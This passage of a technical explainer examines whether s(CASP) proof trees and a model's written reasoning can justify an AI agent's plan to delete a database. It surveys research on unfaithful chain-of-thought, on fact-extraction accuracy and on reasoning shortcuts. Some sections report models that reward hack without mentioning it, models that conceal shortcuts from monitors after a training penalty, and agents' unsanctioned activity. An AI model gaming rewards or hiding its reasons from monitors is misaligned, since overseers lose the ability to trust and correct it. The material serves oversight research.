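| The databases appear in the opposite order. | No |
| `db_old` and `db_test` exchange names. | No, the model should pick the same database under its new name |

If the model still plans to delete `db_old` after the first edit, it either overlooked the new statement or chose the plan for some other reason. If it drops `db_old` after both the first and third edits, it is probably reacting to the mention of billing rather than to the sentence's meaning. If it switches after the last edit to the other database, whose name now contains "old", the name influenced its choice.

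Passing all five tests would not prove that the model reasons as the tree does. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that existing faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally. The objection applies here too. Still, an administrator who knows which facts would have changed the plan knows much more than the tree alone shows. No published study appears to have run this test with s(CASP) trees.

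### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model that chose the plan also writes this text, so the text could contain the real reason for the choice, even a trivial one such as the name of a database.

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* summarises two early studies, both from 2023, that gave grounds to doubt that a model's written reasoning explains its answer. Turpin and colleagues found that models took answers from superficial cues in the prompt and then wrote reasoning that rationalised them. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors, and models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written reasoning.

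Researchers often test for the first problem with a planted hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version that puts a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question. The hint always names an option that the model did not originally choose. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning never mentions the professor, researchers usually call the reasoning unfaithful. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable, since every explanation leaves something out, but an auditor would want to know if a remark like this had changed a plan.

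The evidence closest to planning comes from mazes. In experiments described in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on mazes, the steps the search algorithm A* took to solve them, and the resulting paths. They checked both the steps a model wrote and its final path, and found only a loose connection between the two. Other models, trained with each maze's steps swapped for those from a different maze, did as well or better. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that the advantage showed up especially on problems unlike those in the training data.

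The results show that written steps can improve a plan without being a sound argument for it. The models were trained for the experiment, so the results do not show that the reasoning of general-purpose models is meaningless. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from verifying the solution. They also cite a study in which people who could not check an answer themselves trusted it more after seeing the model's intermediate text or a summary of it, whether the answer was right or wrong. An office that attaches the agent's reasoning to the tree could therefore approve more bad plans.

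Later findings are mixed. *Lie to Me* mentions a comparison in which three models trained for long reasoning were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one kind of hint. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading developers report:

- OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it has more control over what its reasoning contains.
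- Anthropic's audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.
- Google considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning is still legible and informative.

Davies and Bearman also explain why a single faithfulness score is not enough. A model may justify an answer it had already reached, which planted hints can expose. The text it writes may help it compute without describing the computation, and researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops. Or the exact wording may carry hidden information, in which case paraphrasing the text should lower performance.

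The reasons for simple choices may be the hardest to trace. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines models that learned to reward hack, which means earning high training scores through unintended shortcuts. The shortcuts were easy enough to take without any written reasoning, and the models mentioned them inconsistently. Picking a database because of its name is at least as easy, so a model may not mention that reason either.

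Reading the text can still be worthwhile. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI believes that monitoring its agents' reasoning would probably have caught their unsanctioned activity in the incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the office agent writes that it wants to delete `db_old` to hide a mistake, an administrator should stop the plan even if the proof tree is flawless. Finding nothing suspicious in the text is much weaker evidence about the agent's reasons.

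Training can also remove a reason from the text while the behaviour continues. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

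*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during the run, while words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent. In a comparable run without this exposure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but given the comparison, the penalty is the likely cause. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes of such losses, including that the same model usually writes both the reasoning and the graded answer.

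An office that trains its agent on the results of plan checks should grade only the plans, not the written reasoning. If it penalised the agent for writing that `db_old` sounds obsolete, the agent might keep choosing databases by name but stop saying so.

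## How accurate are the facts and rules that neural models supply?

All four facts in the office program are true, so the extraction's precision (the share of extracted facts that are true) is 100%. Its recall (the share of true facts that it found) is four out of six, because it missed `reads(billing, db_old)` and `database(db_new)`. A plan check needs both to be high, since a condition such as `not in_use(db_old)` depends on what the program leaves out. Researchers usually report only a single accuracy figure or the share of correct final answers.

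### Facts from text

Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced STAR in *Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming*. In STAR, a language model turns sentences into predicates, and s(CASP) reasons over them with handwritten rules. The team used two sizes of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, Curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) and Davinci (about 175 billion).

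Their main test was QuaRel, a set of 2,771 questions about physical properties. In one question, a toy car rolls further on a wood floor than on a thick carpet, and the system has to decide which surface has more resistance. The language model translates the question into an observation and two possible conclusions, with the floor as `world1` and the carpet as `world2`:

```
obs(distance, higher, world1)
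conc(friction, higher, world2)
conc(friction, higher, world1)
```

The handwritten rules state how 19 properties relate, for instance that more friction means less speed. s(CASP) adds the observation to the program and checks which conclusion follows. In this example, the conclusion about the carpet follows.

Rajasekharan and colleagues compared STAR with the same models answering directly, after training both versions on QuaRel examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

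| Model and method | Development set | Test set | Friction questions, test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, direct answers | 67.6 | 63.5 | 52.7 |
| Curie with STAR | 86.2 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| Davinci, direct answers | 93.1 | 90.5 | 91.3 |
| Davinci with STAR | 90.6 | 90.5 | 93.5 |

s(CASP) helped the smaller model a great deal, but it helped the larger one only on friction questions and lowered its score on the development set by 2.5 points. Some errors occurred because the model wrote predicates that the program's rules didn't use. When a question mentioned smoke, for example, the model sometimes wrote `smoke` where the rules used `heat`, so no rule applied.

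The scores measure whether answers are correct, and a wrong fact can still lead to a correct answer. If the model had written `speed` instead of `distance` in the toy-car question, the rules would still have led to the correct conclusion that the carpet has more friction, but the proof tree would have contained an observation about speed that isn't in the question.

Davinci answered all 67 of STAR's arithmetic problems correctly with or without s(CASP), but the proof tree published for one of them contains a wrong fact. In that problem, Joan finds 70 seashells, gives some to Sam and has 27 left. The tree reaches the correct answer, 43, but its leaf `has(sam, 27, 2, k)` assigns Joan's 27 remaining shells to Sam. This is probably a misprint, because the extracted facts printed with the problem are correct. Still, a reader who checked only the subtraction would miss it.

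Rajasekharan and colleagues measured extraction accuracy directly for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. After seeing 11 examples, GPT-3 translated 500 restaurant sentences with 89.33% accuracy, counting both predicates and values. The figure doesn't separate invented details from missed ones. The chatbot can make up for some gaps because it is programmed to require certain details, such as the price range, and asks the user for any that are missing. The office program has no list of all the company's services, so it cannot detect omissions.

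STAR's restaurants came from a database that the language model could not alter. When GPT-3 ran the whole conversation alone, with the same database in its prompt, it answered a user's request for an expensive family restaurant by recommending a cheap one and describing its prices as moderate. The later s(CASP) chatbots that Tudor, Zeng and colleagues described divide the work as STAR does.

Recent models extract facts from short, clear texts much more reliably. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate texts with default rules and exceptions into complete answer set programs. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method correctly answered all 200 questions about skeptical truth and 93.8% of 200 questions about credulous truth, the kind that s(CASP) establishes. These scores cover facts and rules together, but they would be hard to reach if the model often misread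 the facts. However, the texts state everything a solver needs, while company documents often do not.

### Facts from images

In images, accuracy depends heavily on what the model has to recognise. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, compared two ways of using vision-language models, which accept both images and text. In direct planning, the model sees the scene, the goal and the available actions, and chooses what to do. In the alternative, the model only supplies facts, and a conventional planner called Fast Downward makes the plan:

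1. The model answers a yes-or-no question about every possible statement, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The answers form the initial state.
2. Fast Downward computes a plan from this state.
3. Before each action, the model checks the preconditions in the current image. After the action, it checks the effects.
4. If an answer conflicts with what the plan expects, the procedure returns to step 1.

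The model has to answer every question, so it can give a wrong answer but cannot omit a fact the way the office extraction did. Merler and colleagues wrote the action rules and question templates by hand, so the model supplied only facts.

The benchmark has 75 tasks in each of two settings. In the first, the agent moves coloured blocks between columns, and the image shows everything. In the second, a simulated robot does household jobs such as sorting groceries or packing food. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full benchmark on the best five: InternVL3.5 38B, InternVL3 78B, Qwen3-VL 32B, Qwen2.5-VL 72B and Gemma-3 27B. They tried four variants of each method. The average percentages of solved tasks were:

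| Setting and method | Simple | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, model supplies facts | 67 | 47 | 24 | 46 |
| Blocks, direct planning | 22 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Household, model supplies facts | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Household, direct planning | 58 | 27 | 18 | 34 |

In the household tasks, the camera shows only part of a room, so the simulator supplied the facts about objects out of view. Direct planners received the same information in words. Merler and colleagues also labelled objects that look identical, such as two books. Even with this help, which left the models to judge only what was visible, most of the tasks failed.

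The accuracy of individual answers explains much of the difference. These are the figures for InternVL3 78B on simple tasks, when it wrote out its reasoning before answering:

| Question | Setting | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is one block on top of another? | Blocks | 100% |
| Is a block in a certain column? | Blocks | 99% |
| Is a block the topmost in its column? | Blocks | 98% |
| Is the robot holding an object? | Household | 87% |
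| Is one object on top of another? | Household | 75% |
| Is an object inside a container? | Household | 73% |
| Is an object within reach? | Household | 72% |
| Are two objects next to each other? | Household | 50% |
| Is a container open? | Household | 41% |

A coin toss would get half of these answers right on average, so the model's answers about open containers were worse than guessing. Some household questions are also vague. People might disagree about how close two objects must be to count as "next to each other", and the answer can depend on the camera angle. The percentages may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because an agent that gets stuck can misjudge the same window several times.

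Direct planning avoids many of these questions because a model can guess from general knowledge that a robot has to open a cupboard before taking something out. To test how much the images matter, Merler and colleagues replaced them with blank ones for InternVL3.5 38B. Direct planning solved 24% of household tasks with or without the real images, although its success rate on the hard ones fell from 20% to zero. In the block setting, its success rate fell from 16% to 4%. When the model supplied facts instead, success dropped to zero in both settings.

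GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, showed the same pattern. It solved 69% of the block tasks when it supplied facts and 13% when it planned directly. In the household, it solved 5% of tasks by supplying facts and 55% by planning directly. An earlier study of a similar system, DKPROMPT, had found a large advantage for supplying facts on five household tasks. According to Merler and colleagues, that study let the fact-based method replan during a task but not the direct planner. ViPlan let both methods replan.

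### How small errors add up

A ViPlan task can require up to 120 correct answers. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, and errors are independent, the chance that *n* answers are all correct is *a*^*n*. For 120 answers, the chance of no errors is 89% at 99.9% accuracy, 30% at 99%, and 9% at 98%.

Real results were better than this formula suggests, because many tasks need fewer answers and some errors do no harm. InternVL3.5 38B answered 98% of the questions in hard block tasks correctly and solved 60% of those tasks. Gemma-3 27B, when writing out its reasoning, answered 96% of the questions in simple block tasks correctly but solved only 28% of those tasks. The 96% includes easy questions about which column is to the left or right of another, and no action depends on those. The model was right only 86% of the time about whether a block is the topmost in its column,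 which determines whether the agent can move it.

Merler and colleagues examined failed runs and found that wrong answers about preconditions did the most damage. In one run, the model wrongly answered that an orange block was not the topmost in its column, so the planner ruled out a necessary move and could find no plan. In another, the model classified an open window as closed, so the robot tried to open it. An error like this can repeat indefinitely. Giving the model its earlier answers and the failed action made little difference.

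Suppose the company has 50 services and wants to delete one database. Checking that no service reads it requires 50 separate judgments, one per service. If each judgment is 99% accurate and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are correct is about 61%.

### Programs written by language models

In STAR and ViPlan, people wrote the rules. An office might want a language model to write them, for instance by translating its data policy into an answer set program. Szeider (2026), in *ASP-Bench*, cites an early study in which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. Results improved greatly once models could run their programs in a solver and correct them.

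ASP-Bench contains 64 problems in ordinary language, such as exam timetables and logic puzzles, each in an easy and a hard version. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 128 versions in every run. It ran code an average of 7.7 times per hard problem, and 26 times for the hardest one, which involved assembling DNA sequences. The perfect score may overstate how well the agent would do on other problems, because Szeider created these with the same model's help. He also refined the agent's instructions by studying its failures on a few of the easy versions.

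Programming contests provide a tougher test. Rodriguez Reiners, Tarzariol and colleagues, in *ALM–ASP*, used GPT-5 in two roles, one that writes the program and one that compares it with the problem description. In their example, every point on a map needs a colour, but the program allows "at most one" colour per point. The checker notices that some points could have no colour at all, and the writer changes the rule to "exactly one". This is how the system performed on problems from three contests for human experts:

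| Contest | Test cases | GPT-5, one attempt without a solver | ALM–ASP | Winning human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 2022 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| 2023 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The human teams had 24 hours in 2021, 12 hours in 2022 and two hours in 2023. ALM–ASP solved all ten problems in a separate set that had required many steps from an earlier agent.

Ishay and Lee used a simpler loop, in which a language model writes a program, clingo runs it, and the same model decides whether to accept the result or revise the program. They tested five models on puzzles, planning tasks and questions about rules with exceptions. The average score rose from 51.3% for direct answers to 78.0% with the loop, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 62.9% to 93.9%.

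A short guide to ASP in the prompt helped the models more than a long one. On the puzzles and planning tasks, the average score was 61.4% with no guide, 70.0% with a guide of 22,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 73.1% with a guide of 2,600 tokens. The long guide seemed to distract the models from the problem. The four models trained for long reasoning left out 46 constraints with no guide, 66 with the long guide, and 32 with the short one.

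### What solver feedback fixes

A solver reports syntax errors, but it cannot tell whether a valid program expresses what the author meant. Ishay and Lee counted the errors that the four reasoning models made on three sets of puzzles, first without revisions and then in the final programs after revisions:

| Error | Without revisions | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not compile | 360 | 18 |
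| The program takes too long | 17 | 9 |
| The program has no stable model | 116 | 104 |
| The program runs but gives a wrong solution | 117 | 127 |

Revision nearly eliminated the first kind of error. Wrong solutions became slightly more common, probably because some programs that had failed to compile now ran and revealed other mistakes.

The models also approved some of these wrong results. Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 989 programs, and 50 of them (5.1%) gave wrong answers. The error rate among approved programs was 8.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.4% for o4-mini, 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and 37.3% for DeepSeek-V3, the only one of the five not trained for long reasoning. Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues acknowledge that a separate checker, as in ALM–ASP, does not guarantee correctness either.

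Revision can even make results worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.5% on the questions about credulous truth without revisions and 93.8% with them.

### Rules tested on correct facts

When a model writes both facts and rules, a wrong answer doesn't show which were at fault. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by taking the facts from human-made or computer-generated annotations. Their programs answer questions about pictures and videos, such as "Is the frisbee yellow?" The annotations list the objects in each scene and break the question into steps, and the model writes only the rules that connect the steps to the objects.

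Each model started with an empty file and had one hour to write rules, test them on example questions and revise them. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues then tested the rules on 200 unseen questions and repeated the experiment three times. The average percentages of correct answers were:

| Author of the rules | Computer-drawn shapes | Photographs | Videos of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.8 | 95.2 |
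| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 97.5 | 95.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 41.8 | 86.7 |
| People | 100 | 77.5 | – |

On photographs, three of the models wrote better rules than the handwritten ones. GPT-5 did much worse, scoring below the 50.2% it reached when it wrote its rules in a single attempt. Many of its failures were questions for which its rules produced no answer, which is easy to notice. The other three models rarely left a question unanswered, and most of their errors were wrong answers that a user could easily mistake for correct ones.

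The scoring is generous for open questions, such as the colour of an object, because an answer counts as correct if it appears in at least one stable model, even if another gives a different colour. For yes-or-no questions, the program must give a single answer.

### Right answers and right rules

A program can pass a test even when one of its rules is missing. Szeider illustrates ASP with a puzzle about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Alice says Bob is a knave, Bob says Alice and Charlie are the same type, and Charlie says Alice is a knight. The only solution is that Bob is a knight and Alice and Charlie are knaves.

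Szeider's program for this puzzle includes the rule

```
:- knave(alice), knave(bob).
```

One rule requires Alice's statement about Bob to be false if she is a knave. Without this rule, the program still allows only the correct solution, so a validator that checks the solution would accept both versions. But suppose Bob instead says that Alice and Charlie are of different types, and someone updates the rules for his statement. The correct solution is then that Alice and Charlie are knights and Bob is a knave, but the program without the rule also allows all three to be knaves.

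The same kind of gap can go unnoticed in rules for checking plans. If a model omitted the condition `not in_use(D)` when translating the office policy, the program would still give the right result for every archived database that no service reads. Only a test with a database in use would expose the mistake.

The four studies differ in how much they reveal about the rules:

| Study | Source of the facts | Written by the model | Measure of success |
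|---|---|---|---|
| Ishay and Lee | Problem text, translated by the model | Facts and rules | Correct final answers |
| Szeider | Problem text, translated by the model | Facts and rules | A solution that passes a validator |
| Rodriguez Reiners and colleagues, contests | Test cases supplied with the problem | A program for all the cases | Correct results on the test cases |
| Higuera Ruiz and colleagues | Annotations | Rules only | Correct answers to unseen questions |

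The contests and the questions about images give the best evidence about rules, because the same program has to work for many cases. None of the studies compared the rules themselves with a correct set. Szeider explains that this is difficult because two correct programs can look very different, and in one earlier benchmark, a comparison with the reference text rejected three out of four correct programs.

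All four studies also had the models write for clingo, whose programs often contain choice rules and aggregates. A model writing for s(CASP) could not use these, and it has probably seen far fewer s(CASP) programs than clingo programs. An office that wants s(CASP) trees may therefore get lower success rates than these studies report.

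## What happens to the tree when a fact is wrong or missing?

A wrong or missing fact does not invalidate the proof, because s(CASP) works only from the program. The tree for `[copy(db_old), delete(db_old)]` would still be valid if all four facts in the office program were false. It proves that if the facts are true, no relevant fact is missing, and the rules describe the office correctly, then the plan breaks no rule and frees the space. But the program omits a relevant fact about the real office, which is that billing reads `db_old`.

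### False facts and missed facts

Whether an error lets a bad plan through depends on whether the rules need a fact or its absence. Suppose a document says that someone will archive `db_old` in December, and the language model records this as already done:

```
holds(archived(db_old), []).
```

The empty list stands for the state before the agent has acted. The agent can now propose `[delete(db_old)]` without copying anything, and the plan passes. But the false fact is a leaf of the tree, so an administrator can look for the archive copy and find none.

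A false fact has the opposite effect if the rules need its absence. If the extraction wrongly added `reads(reports, db_test)`, s(CASP) would refuse to let the agent delete a test database that nobody uses, and the company would only lose some disk space. For missed facts, the two cases change places:

| Error | The rules need the fact, as with `archived` | The rules need its absence, as with `reads` |
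|---|---|---|
| False fact | A bad plan can pass, and the tree shows the false fact. | A good plan can fail. |
| Missed fact | A good plan can fail. | A bad plan can pass, and the tree shows only an absence. |

Merler and colleagues explain that the ViPlan simulator rejected any action by the household robot whose preconditions did not actually hold and left everything unchanged, so a wrongly accepted precondition led only to a failed attempt. The office agent lacks this protection if the server deletes `db_old` whether or not billing needs it.

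### A missed fact as support

With the fixed English patterns, the part of the tree about the use of `db_old` reads roughly as follows. It is built by hand and leaves out the auxiliary lines:

```
there is no evidence that 'in_use' holds (for db_old), because
    'service' holds (for billing), and
    there is no evidence that 'reads' holds (for billing, and db_old), and
    'service' holds (for reports), and
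    there is no evidence that 'reads' holds (for reports, and db_old).
```

Suppose a page of the billing manual mentions the old database, but the language model overlooked it. The third line then describes the program correctly but not the company's documents, which do contain evidence. It also misleads readers about the office, where billing does read the database. An administrator will probably take "no evidence" to mean that someone searched the documents and found nothing.

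The extraction failure thus appears in the tree as a reason for deleting the database. A worse extraction would produce more such reasons. If the language model had found no `reads` facts at all, this part of the tree would look the same, and `?- not in_use(db_new).` would also succeed. A reader cannot tell from the tree whether the search was thorough or even took place.

One of the omitted lines is `not service(S)`, which means there are no other services. An administrator can ask the billing team which databases it uses, but confirming this line requires a complete list of the company's services.

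Adding the missing fact removes the conclusion:

```
reads(billing, db_old).
```

When s(CASP) tests the `forall` for billing, it can no longer prove `not reads(billing, db_old)`. The `forall` fails, so `not in_use(db_old)`, the permission to delete and the whole plan fail too. The query `?- in_use(db_old).` now succeeds, with the new fact as a leaf in its tree. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new premise can overturn an old conclusion. The earlier tree is still a correct proof from the earlier program, so an office that files its trees should keep the facts with them.

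### Names, meanings and dates

The language model can also find the right sentence and still produce the wrong fact. If the billing manual calls the old database "the legacy ledger", the extraction may add

```
reads(billing, legacy_ledger).
```

s(CASP) treats different constants as different things. It therefore proves `not reads(billing, db_old)` by noting that `db_old` differs from `legacy_ledger`, which is false in the office. The `long` setting shows this comparison, but the default setting hides it. The reverse mistake is to use one name for two things. If a branch office has its own `db_old`, a record of that database's archive copy could justify deleting the wrong one.

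The language model can also use a predicate in the wrong sense. The deletion rule is meant to protect every service that depends on a database, but the model may take `reads` to mean only a direct connection. If billing gets its data from a file that a script exports from `db_old` every night, the model may leave out the fact that billing reads `db_old`. The omission is correct under the model's definition, but billing still stops working after the deletion.

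Other facts are true when the model extracts them and become false later. Suppose the reports team finds an error in `db_new` and switches back to `db_old`. The fact `reads(reports, db_new)` is now false, and `reads(reports, db_old)` is missing. The false fact does no harm to this plan check, but because of the missing one, the check doesn't account for a second user of `db_old`. The facts have no dates, so the tree looks the same before and after the switch.

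### Wrong rules

The rule for `in_use` considers only services. If accountants open `db_old` directly from their spreadsheets every day, `not in_use(db_old)` can succeed even when the program's facts about services are complete and correct.

A wrong rule is harder to find from the tree than a false fact. If the rules are right and the conclusion is false, at least one leaf must be false, so a reader could find the error by checking every leaf. If a rule is wrong, the conclusion can be false even when every leaf is true. A wrong rule also affects every plan that uses it, while a false fact about `db_old` affects only plans that depend on that fact.

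### What consistency rules catch

A rule without a head can reject some wrong sets of facts. The office could require that services read only databases:

```
:- reads(S, D), not database(D).
```

The four-fact program breaks this rule. It includes the fact that `reports` reads `db_new`, but the extraction missed `database(db_new)`. The program therefore has no stable model, so every query fails in default s(CASP) and the agent deletes nothing. The rule detects only the less dangerous of the two omissions, and adding `database(db_new)` would satisfy it even if the other fact were still missing.

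Another rule could require every service to read at least one database:

```
reads_some(S) :- reads(S, D).
:- service(S), not reads_some(S).
```

This rule catches the missing fact about billing, because the program lists no database that billing reads. But if billing also used `db_new` and the extraction had found that, the plan would pass with the other fact still missing. The rule may also be wrong about the office, since some service there might need no database, and the rule would then make a correct program inconsistent.

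s(CASP)'s automatic ban on a statement together with its classical negation helps when documents disagree. If one document says that billing reads `db_old` and another says that it does not, and the language model extracts both statements, the program has no stable model. The closed-world rule from the first section offers no such protection. It derives `-reads(billing, db_old)` only when `reads(billing, db_old)` is missing, so the two can never conflict.

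All these rules compare statements in the program with one another, so an error passes if it fits the rest:

| Error | A case that a rule can catch | A similar case that passes |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | Billing reads `reports`, which is not a database. | Reports reads `db_test`, which is a database. |
| Missed fact | Billing reads no database. | Billing reads only `db_new`. |
| Two names | `legacy_ledger` has no `database` fact. | Both names have one. |
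| Wrong sense | Another document uses the word differently and produces a contradiction. | All documents use the word in the same wrong sense. |
| Outdated fact | A newer document contradicts it. | All the documents are out of date. |
| Wrong rule | Another rule forbids what it allows. | No other rule covers the case. |

### How likely is it that every leaf is true?

Suppose a tree rests on 20 extracted facts, each true with probability 0.98. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so the chance of at least one error is about 0.33. If the errors are not independent, the chance of at least one can be higher or lower, but it cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, 20 × 0.02 = 0.40.

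The chance that at least one of the 20 facts is wrong depends on what causes the errors. If all the facts come from one document, and the only risk is a 2% chance that the document describes a different office, the chance of any error is 2%, but all 20 facts may then be false at once. If two errors never occur together, the chance of an error is 40%. Each fact is 98% accurate in both situations, so an office cannot tell from the accuracy alone which one it faces.

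The conclusion can also be true when some leaves are false. Suppose the company shut down billing last month, but billing's old settings still list `db_old`, and the program has not changed. Two leaves of the deletion tree are now false: `service(billing)`, because billing is no longer a service, and `not reads(billing, db_old)`, because the settings still name the database. If no other service uses `db_old`, the conclusion that it is not in use is still true. So if the rules are correct, the chance that all the leaves are true is a lower bound on the chance that the conclusion is true.

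### Fifty possible exceptions

An absence needs a different calculation because its reliability depends on how common the missing fact is and how well the extraction finds it. For example, suppose each of 50 services has a 1% chance of reading a certain database. The extraction finds 90% of actual readers, produces no false positives, and in this case reports no readers.

For one service, there are two ways to get this result. Either the service does not read the database (probability 0.99), or it does and the extraction missed it (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001). The chance that a service reads the database although the extraction found nothing is therefore

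```
0.001 / (0.99 + 0.001) ≈ 0.00101
```

If the services are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 reads the database is

```
1 − (1 − 0.00101)^50 ≈ 0.049
```

A report of no readers is wrong about 4.9% of the time. It is still informative, because the chance of at least one reader was 39.5% before the search. One wrong report in 20 may be acceptable if the agent wants to move a file that someone can move back, but it is a high risk for a permanent deletion.

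The result changes quickly with the assumptions. The table shows how often a report of no readers would be wrong:

| Share of existing readers found | Each service has a 1% chance of reading the database | Each service has a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 23.1% |
| 50% | 22.3% | 72.7% |

Precision is 100% in every cell, because the extraction never invents a reader.

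A second search can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule from safety engineering that two redundant components that fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/*n*, fail together at a rate of at most 1/*n*². Two independent searches that each miss 10% of readers would together miss 1%, and the risk in the example would fall from 4.9% to 0.5%. But the second search doesn't help if both miss a reader because the same scanned contract is illegible, or if the documents never mention the reader.

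### Right answers from wrong concepts

Errors can also be systematic and still leave the answers correct. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It can arise when a neural network turns an input into concepts, fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer, and training rewards only the answer.

Their simplest example is a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits from sums. It is trained on a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It could learn the digits correctly, but it could also learn to read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 is also 9 and 1 + 4 is also 5. Both networks get a perfect score on the training examples, but the second adds the 4 and the 2 and gets 7 instead of 6.

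Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count such solutions. Let *g* be the true concepts in an input, α(*g*) the concepts that the network records, and β the rules that produce the answer. The network gets every training answer right if

```
β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every combination g in the training data
```

The intended solution records every concept as it is. Every other α that meets the condition is a shortcut, and there can be many. In the example from the first section, the car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian. If neither is present, the network has to record neither, because only that combination lets the car go. For each of the other three combinations, it can record a red light, a pedestrian or both, since the car stops in all three cases. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 solutions, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

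More data would not help here, because the count already includes every possible combination. In one experiment, three kinds of system trained on every combination of three bits to tell whether their sum was odd or even. All 30 near-perfect models of each kind had learned a shortcut. None learned one when the researchers made the network process each concept separately. That design did not prevent shortcuts in a digit task whose training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. There, the systems scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums, but no higher than 0.3 on the digits.

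The results on real driving scenes were less extreme. A system with 21 concepts scored 71.4 on its choice of action and 39.4 on the concepts. When the researchers also trained it on labelled concepts, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell slightly, to 68.2.

A shortcut becomes dangerous when someone changes the rules. Suppose an ambulance uses the same network, but with a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency. If the network records pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance will drive on in an emergency even when people are in the road. Formal verification would not reveal the problem, because a proof that the car always stops for `pedestrian` covers only the cases in which the network records that concept. The network's confidence is also a poor warning, because such systems tend to assign high confidence to badly learned concepts.

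*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. If the rules treat two concepts alike, a network can swap them without breaking any rule. The office's consistency rules also treat all databases alike, so they would accept a program in which the extraction had swapped `db_old` and `db_new` throughout.

If the office trained its extraction model only on whether administrators agreed with the result of each plan check, the model could learn a shortcut. Administrators might always refuse to delete personnel files, for legal reasons that the program has no rule for. The model could then learn to falsely record billing as a reader of those files, with the fact `reads(billing, db_staff)`. s(CASP) would correctly reject the deletion, but the tree would contain a false reason. If the company later shut down billing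 and removed it from the program, the deletion would pass the check.

Most extraction with language models does not involve such training, and Marconato and colleagues leave open whether these models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They expect training on large amounts of varied data to help models distinguish many basic concepts. They also cite a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models had to produce both concepts and programs to solve a task. The models made up symbols that did not match the input and still reached high accuracy.

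### The proof and the world model

The office's problem is a small case of a wider dispute about proofs of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers of powerful AI systems should provide safety guarantees with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the office, the facts and the effects of actions form the world model, the preconditions and the goal form the specification, and s(CASP) is the verifier.

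Under the proposal, the world model should cover all future effects that matter for the specification and err on the side of caution where possible. The office program does neither, because it cannot represent a service that stops working and it treats a service it has few facts about as harmless.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that such a proof hasn't solved the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024) adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even with complete rules for physics, chemistry and biology, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data about the world.

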